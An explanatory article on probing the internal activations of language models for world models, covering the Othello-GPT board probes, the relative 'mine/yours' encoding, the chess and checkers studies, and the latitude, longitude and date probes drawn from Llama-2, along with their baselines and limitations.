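# Board and map pictures drawn from the inner states of language models: what they show about world models

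## What do these pictures show, and what argument did they enter?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually the next word of a text. To make a prediction, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, and since 2022 researchers have drawn pictures from those lists. This line of work began with two pictures.

One picture shows an Othello board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8x8 grid, and they flip any row of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves. They then trained a far smaller model, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the language model's internal numbers. They drew the predictions as a board and coloured each square by the probe's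 confidence.

The other picture is a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed place names to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. Their map plots the probe's predictions for places it was not trained on, and the dots form recognisable continents.

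Neither model received any images. The Othello model received the names of squares, and Llama-2 received text, which includes many sentences about where places are.

### The dispute in 2022

Li and colleagues wanted to know what a network has learned when it predicts sequences well. It may have learned only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations in the data with no model of the process that produced them. For Othello, the list might include which openings are common, or that players tend to reach the corner squares late. Alternatively, the network may have learned a world model, an internal representation of the board that it uses to work out which moves are possible. The difference matters because a correlation that holds in the training data may fail on other kinds of data.

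The best-known sceptical argument came from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn that relation. To illustrate this, they imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages of two stranded English speakers. Eventually it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it never had a way to connect the words with the things they refer to.

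A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the point more broadly in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning.

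The phrase "any model of the world" is more open to challenge from these pictures than Bender and Koller's argument is, since a probe might find something that deserves the name. On Bender and Koller's definitions, a network could encode a perfect map of Italy and still have no link between the word "Rome" and the city. They already accepted that probes find grammatical structure in language models, and they counted that structure as form.

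The sceptics also had experimental evidence. Bender and Koller cited a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, an early language model from Google, did surprisingly well. When other researchers added negated versions of the questions, its score fell to chance, because it had relied on words in the original set that correlated with the right answers.

Researchers could also study the question in games, where the true state of the world is always known. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on chess games in a notation that names the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches. If they stopped a game halfway through a move, after "f1", the model's next token showed where it would send the piece on f1. If that piece was a bishop, the answer "g1" would suggest that the model had lost track of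 it, because bishops move only diagonally. Each test case stopped a game after 51 to 100 moves, and none of these move sequences had appeared in the training data. The model named a legal destination in 97.7% of test cases after training on 200,000 games, and in 74.0% after training on 15,000.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model's behaviour. They inferred from its moves that it tracked the pieces, but did not look for the board among its internal numbers, as Li and colleagues later did with their Othello model. Researchers still use chess to study world models, sometimes with a different training task. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to predict the complete game state after every move, so these networks, unlike the Othello model, receive the board as a training target.

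### How to read a network from the inside

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in Othello, the names of squares. At each position in a sequence, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure, called next-token prediction, does not directly train the model to represent boards or coordinates.

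The network computes in layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns these lists into new ones, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers in these lists are called *activations*. The Othello model has eight layers, with 512 activations per token in each, and the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 per token in each layer. A single activation rarely means anything to a human reader, so researchers use probes.

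The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network had only three activations, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that a probe for latitude had settled on

$$\text{latitude} = 5 + 20a + 5b - 10c.$$

If the name "Oslo" produces the activations 2, 1 and −1, the probe predicts 5 + 40 + 5 + 10 = 60 degrees north. If "Nairobi" produces 0, −1 and 0.1, the same formula gives −1, or one degree south of the equator. Both predictions are about right. To find the weights, the researcher collects many names with known latitudes and has a computer choose weights that make the prediction errors small. This doesn't change the network. For a property with a few possible values, such as the state of an Othello square, the probe computes one sum each for black, white and empty, and predicts the one with the largest sum.

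A probe of this kind is *linear*. A *nonlinear* probe has a hidden layer. It computes several weighted sums, applies a simple function to each, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. It can detect properties that no single weighted sum can, such as whether two activations have the same sign. But the probe may compute part of the property itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network represents the property plainly. Li and colleagues drew their boards with nonlinear probes, while Gurnee and Tegmark drew their map with a linear one.

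Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples. If it has as many weights as examples, it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of the probe's training and score it only on these *held-out items*. Li and colleagues held out a fifth of their data.

For quantities like latitude the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

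$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the probe}}{\text{sum of squared errors of always guessing the average}}$$

If three cities lie at latitudes 60, 30 and 0, guessing the average, 30, for each gives squared errors of 900, 0 and 900, or 1,800 in all. A probe that predicts 50, 30 and 10 has squared errors totaling 200, so its R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For Othello squares, researchers report error rates, which also need a comparison because always answering "empty" is right a little more than half the time.

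Principal components let researchers plot activations without using any labels. Each list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two or three components keeps as much of the spread as possible, but it may not show the pattern the researcher is looking for. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components of their data grouped names by the type of thing they referred to, so a plot of the first components for place names would probably have sorted them by kind before it sorted them by location.

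In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) had already applied linear probes to colour. They took activations for 18 common colour words from BERT and two similar models, and fitted weighted sums to map them onto CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance matches how different two colours look to people. To check that the probe was not just memorising, they repeated the fit with the colour coordinates shuffled and subtracted that score from the real one. The best models scored 0.76 to 0.78.

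Abdou and colleagues also tested vectors that did not come from a language model. Plain counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72. A *static word embedding*, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence around it, scored 0.72. They concluded that the language models encoded colour space markedly better, but on this measure the margin is only a few hundredths, so much of what the probe recovered was available from word statistics alone.

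### Three claims under one name

"The network has a world model" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the world state, such as the discs on the board or the position of a city, is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations on held-out items. The evidence is high accuracy on those items, which both pictures show. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves caution that a probe's success does not imply that the model uses the information. The preprint *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that accurate probes, even ones that succeed on held-out names, are not enough to distinguish a representation of the world from associations among words, though it does not conclude that language models lack world models.

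A stronger claim is that the network *uses* the state. Evidence for this has to come from an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different state, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match. Kenneth Li explained the difference between decoding a state and showing that it is used with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves itself. One day they find birdseed on the sill, arranged like the current position. The position can be decoded from the seeds, but the crow might not be using them. Then one player secretly rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which suggests that it uses them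 to choose its moves.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines this idea mathematically, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. A camera films a room, and a network turns the image into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation splits into two steps, one that maps the image to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and one that maps that position alone to the commands. The definition covers the state of the world at a given moment, and the paper leaves modelling the effects of actions to future work.

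The most demanding claim is that the model is *coherent*, meaning that its outputs fit one consistent world and its rules, even in unusual situations and on new tasks. Editing one square and watching the next move cannot establish this, so researchers have to test outputs widely, including where ordinary data gives little guidance. For example, the chess model's top choice was legal 97.7% of the time, but when Toshniwal and colleagues took as many of its top answers as there were legal destinations, only 85.6% of those answers were legal. They attributed this to training on real games, in which people play sensible moves and leave most legal ones unplayed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), another preprint, accepts that networks can internalise game states and geographical coordinates, but describes them as often reactive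 rather than truly predictive.

### What the drawer supplies

The two pictures are persuasive partly because of choices made by the people who drew them. For the Othello board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square. They specified in advance that each square had three possible contents, computed the correct answers from the rules of the game, and laid the predictions out as a grid. If every probe guessed at random, the result would still be an 8x8 board, but with the wrong discs on it. The network supplies only the activations that the probes use to make their predictions, so the evidence is the error rate, and the board is a convenient way to display it. Li acknowledges the assumption in The Gradient and leaves open whether one could recover the form of the board and the rules without knowing them beforehand.

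With the map, more of the evidence comes from how the dots are arranged, because the probe isn't given the locations of held-out towns. But Gurnee and Tegmark gave it the latitude and longitude of every place in its training set. Those labels set the map's orientation and scale, and they may supply more than that, a concern Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. Suppose the network represented only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no signal for each country. A linear probe could weight each signal by that country's latitude, do the same for longitude, and so place every French town at the centre of France and every Peruvian town at the centre of Peru. The map would look good from a distance, but the probe would have learned where the countries are from the labels.

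## How is a game board drawn from a model that has seen only moves?

Othello suits this kind of experiment because its rules are short, yet one move can change discs several squares away. Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc goes on an empty square and traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins.

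Li and colleagues name a square by a letter for its row, counted from the top, and a number for its column, so C4 lies directly below B4. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Here is the middle of the board at the start and after each of the first two moves of a game:

```
      start        Black: C5      White: C4
     3 4 5 6        3 4 5 6        3 4 5 6
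C    . . . .        . . B .        . W B .
D    . B W .        . B B .        . W B .
E    . W B .        . W B .        . W B .
F    . . . .        . . . .        . . . .
```

Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, so White must now trap a black disc between E4 and a new white disc. Three squares allow that: C4 traps D4, C6 traps D5 diagonally, and E6 traps E5. In the diagram, White plays C4 and D4 turns white.

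The written record of this game is just "C5, C4". It shows which squares the players have filled, but not that D5 and D4 changed colour. Anyone who wants to know the legal moves has to work out those flips, and by move 40 a disc may have flipped many times.

### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained a network they call Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. The network has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. Each token enters as a list of 512 numbers, which start out random and change during training. Nothing in the input marks C4 as a neighbour of B4.

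The randomness of these games helps because good moves are no more likely than bad ones. The best prediction therefore spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves and gives none to the rest. After C5, that means about a third each for C4, C6 and E6. Games between people show less clearly which moves are legal, because people leave most legal moves unplayed.

To test the trained network, Li and colleagues gave it the opening part of unseen games and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. They also trained a second network on about 140,000 recorded games between people, and its error rate was 5.17%.

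This test checks only the top prediction. In the preprint *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network trained on synthetic games gives to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but rises with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58. So the network follows Othello's rules very well but not perfectly, and does worst near the end.

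Li and colleagues tested whether the network could have memorised the games. Black has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. They removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. When tested on games that open with C5, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. A stored table of whole games can't produce that result, since none of its training games had that opening. The test is less informative about subtler kinds of memory, because C5 still appears later in other games and, as Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

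### From activations to a coloured grid

To draw the board after "C5, C4", a researcher runs the two tokens through the network and records the 512 activations at the second token after a chosen layer. A token's activations never depend on later tokens, so only the activations at C4 can reflect both moves.

Replaying many games by the rules gives a large set of pairs, each with 512 activations and the true contents of a square, and each square's probe trains on its own pairs. In its linear version the probe is

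$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights, for the black, white and empty scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If the scores for D5 were 4 for black, 1 for white and 0 for empty (invented numbers), the probe would put the probability of black at about 94%.

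The nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)).$$

Here ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero.

The picture is the 64 predictions arranged as a board, with each square shaded to show its prediction. Using a separate set of probes for each layer, one can draw the board after every layer and see it become clearer.

Li and colleagues could hardly recover the board with linear probes, which had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer. Even at the best layer, they got about 13 of the 64 squares wrong. Nonlinear probes did far better. Their error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, or about one wrong square per board, and then rose to 4.6% after the last. For the network trained on human games, the best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4%, or about six wrong squares.

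Li and colleagues split their pairs at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets, which made the test slightly less strict. Later teams tested their probes on whole unseen games and still got accurate boards, so the random split probably made little difference.

Li and colleagues reasonably but incorrectly concluded from the gap between 20% and 2% that the network's representation of the board was too complicated for weighted sums.

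### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same trained network but replaced the labels black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. With the new labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right on 1,000 held-out games, while their linear probes using the old labels never passed 75%.

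The three central squares below, taken from the game above, show how the two kinds of label come apart.

| Square | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |

White's move flips the disc on D4, but its relative label ("mine" or "yours") stays the same because the turn also passes to the other player. The discs on D5 and E4 aren't flipped, so their relative labels change. A disc that goes unflipped for ten moves keeps its colour, but its relative label switches ten times.

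Tracking discs as "mine" and "yours" is convenient for predicting legal moves. The network has to predict both Black's and White's moves, and in relative terms both players follow the same rule, which is to fill an empty square that traps some of "yours" between two of "mine". If the network tracked colours instead, it would need a separate version of the rule for each player.

A linear probe fails on the colours, even though the network plainly carries the relative labels, because a disc's colour depends on both its label and whose turn it is. Let $r$ be +1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when $r$ and $t$ have the same sign. No weighted sum $ur + vt + b$ can be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one, because the sums for the two black cases add up to $2b$, and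 so do the sums for the two white cases.

- Black discs occur when $r$ and $t$ are both +1 or both −1. The two sums are $u + v + b$ and $-u - v + b$. Both must be positive, and they add up to $2b$, so $b$ is positive.
- White discs occur when the signs differ. The sums are $u - v + b$ and $-u + v + b$. Both must be negative, and they also add up to $2b$, so $b$ is negative.

No number is both, so no such sum exists. Computing separate scores for black and white doesn't help, because the difference between the two scores is also a weighted sum.

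A hidden layer with two units solves this problem. If $r$ encodes whose disc is on a square and $t$ encodes whose turn it is, $\text{ReLU}(r + t) + \text{ReLU}(-r - t)$ equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The nonlinear probes of 2022 may well have done something similar, taking these two plain signals from the network and combining them into a colour, in which case part of the black-and-white board came from the probes.

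The argument assumes that the network holds the relative label and the turn as separate signals. If it also held the colour, a linear probe would have found it. Linear probes for colour score close to what a probe would get if it identified every empty square and guessed at random on the rest, which suggests that the network doesn't hold the colour. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so such a probe would score 53% plus half of 47%, or roughly 76%.

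Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reached the same result with a network of the same design that they trained themselves. In the table, the two columns for black/white labels come from Li and colleagues, and the last column comes from Hazineh and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of squares the probe got wrong.

| After layer | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
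|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The linear probe, which has better labels, beats the more powerful nonlinear colour probe at every layer. At its best, it gets about one square wrong in every three boards. It also stays accurate after the last layer, where the colour probe gets worse. The colour probe may get worse because the record of whose turn it is fades once it is of little further use to the network, but this is a guess.

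Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even a network with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the large network. However, interventions gave no sign that the one-layer network uses this board information.

With the right labels, linear probes can recover more than the positions of the discs. Nanda and colleagues trained one to mark which discs the latest move had flipped, so after C5 it should mark only D5. Very few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would be right most of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The probe scored 97.1 out of 100 at the best layer. Cao and colleagues fed illegal moves to the network and found that linear probes separate them from legal ones. The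 probes also distinguish between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal on the other player's turn.

A later test also supports the relative board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a preprint that re-examines a range of probing results, tested the network that Li and colleagues released and got 99% accuracy from a linear probe with relative labels. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest in this encoding.

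Another preprint, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board in the same activations. A linear probe after layer 5 got 99.4% of squares right. The researchers then erased the directions that this probe relied on and trained a new one on what was left. It scored 33%, which they call random, and they conclude that the representation is unique. The figure is odd, since a probe that always answered "empty" should be right about half the time on ordinary positions. The test also covers only linear probes, so it could miss a copy encoded nonlinearly. Still, the low score is evidence against a clean linear duplicate, which would have let the second probe score high.

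### Chess

Othello with random moves is an artificial case, and the board picture drawn from networks trained on human games was poor. But Li and colleagues' dataset of human games was small and its players were trying to win, so it was hard to tell which of these made the picture poor.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used human chess games, of which there are billions online. He trained two networks, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million games, 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset. Each network received a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character, so a token was less than a whole move. The larger network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. In a sample of 100 generated games, none matched a training game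 beyond the tenth turn, so the moves weren't just copied from memorized games.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen therefore trained 13-way linear probes, with one set of 64 for positions where White is to move and another for positions where Black is. Within each set, a white piece always has the same owner relative to the player about to move, so labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them "mine" or "yours". On 10,000 held-out games, the best probes correctly identified 99.6% of squares for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. Probes on networks with random weights identified about 75%.

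That 75% reflects how easy many chess squares are to guess, since much of the board is empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) checked how much such squares affect the score of a linear probe on a chess network. Leaving out empty squares and pieces still in their starting position lowered the probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98. The paper also notes that linear probes on chess networks, like those on Othello networks, had succeeded only with relative labels and failed with white and black.

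Unlike the Othello boards, Karvonen's pictures use a separate heat map for each kind of piece, because a single grid gets crowded with 13 possible states per square. The map for the black king shows where the probe places it and shades the other squares by how unlikely the king is to be there. Almost all the uncertainty is about squares near Black's side, and White's half is nearly ruled out. A map like this shows both the most probable answer and the mistakes the probe comes close to making.

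The board could be read most accurately after layer 6 in the 8-layer network, but the 16-layer network needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. The deeper network spread the work over more layers, though it might have been expected to finish the board early and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

Human games, unlike random ones, also have players of different strengths. Karvonen trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% when the network's weights were random. Player strength helps predict the next move, but the transcripts don't include it.

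### Checkers

The results for checkers are weaker. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (*CheckersGPT*, 2024) trained networks of one to eight layers on 22,607 human games and, separately, on 16 million random ones, again character by character. Their probes classified each of the 32 dark squares, the only ones used in play, as mine, yours or empty.

For the 8-layer network trained on human games, accuracy rose from 78.3% after the first layer to 86.6% after the seventh, about eleven percentage points above the 75.7% or so obtained with random weights. Even at 86.6%, four or five of the 32 squares are wrong. The one-layer network scored 72.6%, below its own random-weight baseline. Joshi and colleagues, who ran no interventions, describe their finding as a hint of a world model and call their measure a weak signal.

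The network trained on random games produced very few valid games, yet a probe could read the board from its inner states as well as from the other network's, with 87.2% accuracy after the sixth layer. The validity test was strict, because one wrong character invalidated a whole game. Even so, the network did not play reliably despite having a board that a probe could read this well.

The reason checkers lags so far behind is unclear. The human dataset was small, and the network trained on random games never learned to play properly, so the gap may be due more to incomplete training than to the game itself.

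### Seven language models and a different method

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), each once from scratch and once after pretraining on text. With the full synthetic dataset, every version's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on text gave no clear advantage, and with less Othello data it often made predictions worse.

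So the ability to learn legal moves isn't special to one small network. Their evidence about the board is another matter, because Yuan and Søgaard didn't train board probes. They worried that a probe can latch onto accidental correlations, and that 64 separate probes reveal nothing about how the squares relate to each other. Instead they compared the models with one another. They gave two models the same games, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear map $W$ that makes

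$$\lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

as small as possible, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two sets of activations. In the supervised version the fitting procedure receives matched positions from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version it has to find the correspondence without being told which positions match. They then measured how closely the mapped activations of one model point in the same direction as those of the other, with 100% for identical directions.

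The similarities ranged from 69.2% to 97.2% and were highest for Bart and Mistral on synthetic games in the unsupervised version. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 99% for "unsupervised grounding", which is higher than any of these similarities. Yuan and Søgaard consider the similarities much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

That seems too generous. Agreement between two networks shows that they have learned something in common, but not necessarily the board. Two networks trained on the same games could agree because both track the move number or the same surface statistics. The versions compared had also been trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, on synthetic games, Bart's top prediction was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%. Since models with such high error rates can apparently reach 97% similarity, a high similarity can't be a sign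 that both have the board right.

Yuan and Søgaard also drew a picture of their own. They took a model's top predicted next move, found the three squares whose token lists were most similar to that move's, and shaded them on a board. In the two models they show, the most similar square was next to the predicted one. Separate probes leave open whether anything in the network reflects the layout of the board. These examples bear on that question, but there are too few to settle it.

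### Where the grid comes from

A board drawn with linear probes consists of 192 directions in the model's activation space, three for each of the 64 squares. The researchers choose where each square goes in the picture, so shuffling the squares would not change how any probe works.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in the preprint *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure among those 192 directions. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them only when it makes a prediction. From the activations it first computes a small table of numbers, $B$, using weighted sums. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is then

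$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B f_c,$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for the square and $f_c$ the vector for the label. To ask whether D5 is "mine", the probe applies the D5 vector and the "mine" vector to the table. To ask the same about D6 it swaps the square vector and keeps everything else. This arrangement is called a tensor product representation, an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to explain how a network could store which item fills which role.

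The probe needs square vectors with 52 dimensions and label vectors with just 2 to reach 99% accuracy. One label dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The probe has 56,582 weights, 57.5% of the 98,304 in the ordinary linear probes.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the 192 directions were just redundant enough for any compression method to achieve the same saving. They compressed the linear probes with a standard technique that keeps the most important shared directions and ignores the division into squares and labels. With the same number of weights, this reached only 85%, and it needed about 50% more weights to reach 99%. The division into squares and labels therefore captures something real about how the directions are related.

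During training, the probe treats the squares as 64 items in no particular order, with no information that D5, for example, lies beside D6. Yet when Lee and colleagues found the vectors nearest to each square's vector, about 60% of them belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. In a three-dimensional plot, the 64 points form a curved, saddle-like surface on which the rows and columns are visible.

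Some of the board layout that a probe finds could come from the game and not from the network. Flips happen along lines, so nearby squares tend to hold discs of the same colour, and a probe might pick up the layout from that alone. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with an artificial code. They gave every combination of square and label a random vector and encoded each real board as the sum of its 64 vectors. They trained one probe on these encoded boards and another on boards with randomly coloured squares, and both reached 99% accuracy on their own data. The row and column distance between two squares predicts the similarity of their probe vectors with an R² of 0.54 for the real network, 0.24 for the artificial code on real boards, and 0.03 for the randomly coloured boards.

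The statistics of Othello positions alone produce a fair amount of the grid, and the network's activations add much more. This partly answers the question Li left open, whether one could recover the form of the board without knowing it beforehand. But Lee and colleagues still had to specify in the probe that there are 64 squares with three possible labels, and they list needing this prior knowledge as a limitation. They also don't claim that the network itself stores squares and labels as separate vectors.

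## How are maps and timelines drawn from a language model?

Researchers can compute the right label for every square of an Othello board from the list of moves, but they can't compute Lima's latitude from its name. To draw a map, Gurnee and Tegmark needed long lists of real places with their coordinates, and a model that had already read about those places. They used Llama-2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, without further training. They released their study in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

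### Six lists of names

They compiled three lists of places and three of things with dates.

| Dataset | Names | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | cities, natural features and structures |
| United States | 29,997 | cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural features and structures |
| New York City | 19,838 | schools, churches, transport facilities, bridges, public housing and the like |
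| Historical figures | 37,539 | people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with year of death |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, with publication date |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, assuming that a model is unlikely to have learned about places that hardly anyone looks up. They used the English Wikipedia, so the list leans towards the English-speaking world. They also noticed that the list has many more railway stations for the United Kingdom than for any other country. A probe could exploit this by learning that stations tend to be there.

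For each name, the researchers recorded the activations at its last token after every layer, because activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole name. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The last token would then have belonged to "Iowa", and the probe could have predicted the location from the state's name alone. To prevent this, they moved the state or province to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

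Closely related names could also make the test too easy. If one building of New York University were in the training set and another in the test set, the probe would only have to recognise the university. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all the buildings of a complex in the same set, and did the same with all the works of an author, musician or director.

### From activations to dots

The probe is linear, and they fitted it by ridge regression, which chooses the weights

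$$\hat{W} = \underset{W}{\arg\min}\; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

$A$ is a table with one row per training name and one column per activation, which makes 4,096 columns for the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 for the largest. $Y$ holds the true answers, in two columns for latitude and longitude or one column for a date. $W$ holds the weights, so $AW$ is the table of predictions. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty for large weights. On the right, $A^\top$ is $A$ with rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

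To see what the penalty does, suppose there is only one activation, which is 1 for one town and 2 for another, and the towns lie 10 and 20 degrees north of the average. The formula gives a weight of $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 20)/(1^2 + 2^2 + \lambda)$, or $50/(5 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the weight is 10, and the probe fits both towns exactly. With $\lambda = 5$ the weight is 5, and the predictions shrink to 5 and 10 degrees. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training names. Gurnee and Tegmark set $\lambda$ by leaving out training names one at a time and checking which value gave the best predictions for them.

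To draw the map, the researchers multiplied each held-out name's activations by the probe's weights $\hat{W}$ and put a dot at the resulting latitude and longitude. The dot's colour shows the place's true continent, or its true state on the map of the United States, so a dot in the middle of Africa with another continent's colour is visibly misplaced. For dates, the probe returns one number, which gives the dot's position along a time axis. The published maps and timelines use activations from layer 50 of the largest model's 80 layers and show only held-out items.

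### How accurate the pictures are

In all three models, R² rises steadily through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The table gives the scores 60% of the way through each model. Its last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, which predicted the same coordinates and dates without a language model, using only counts of every sequence of two to four characters in the name.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling only |
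|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, because a name's letters often indicate its language and a name like "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. But for the world map, most of what spelling misses can be decoded from the largest model's activations, which close 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect one.

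Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score on New York, since most of the places are obscure, but they were struck by how far the largest model outscored the others. They suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. The spelling score weakens that suggestion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the largest model's 0.359, and the two smaller models score below that range. *How High Is 0.6?* points out that borough names and numbers in the strings could produce scores like these, and that larger models might make better use of them. The preprint also reran the smallest model's New York probe and got 0.218 against the published 0.219, so the published score is reproducible.

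Older language models are another possible comparison, besides spelling. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Sebastian Ruder pointed out that much older models had also produced map-like representations, and he asked for direct comparisons with them.

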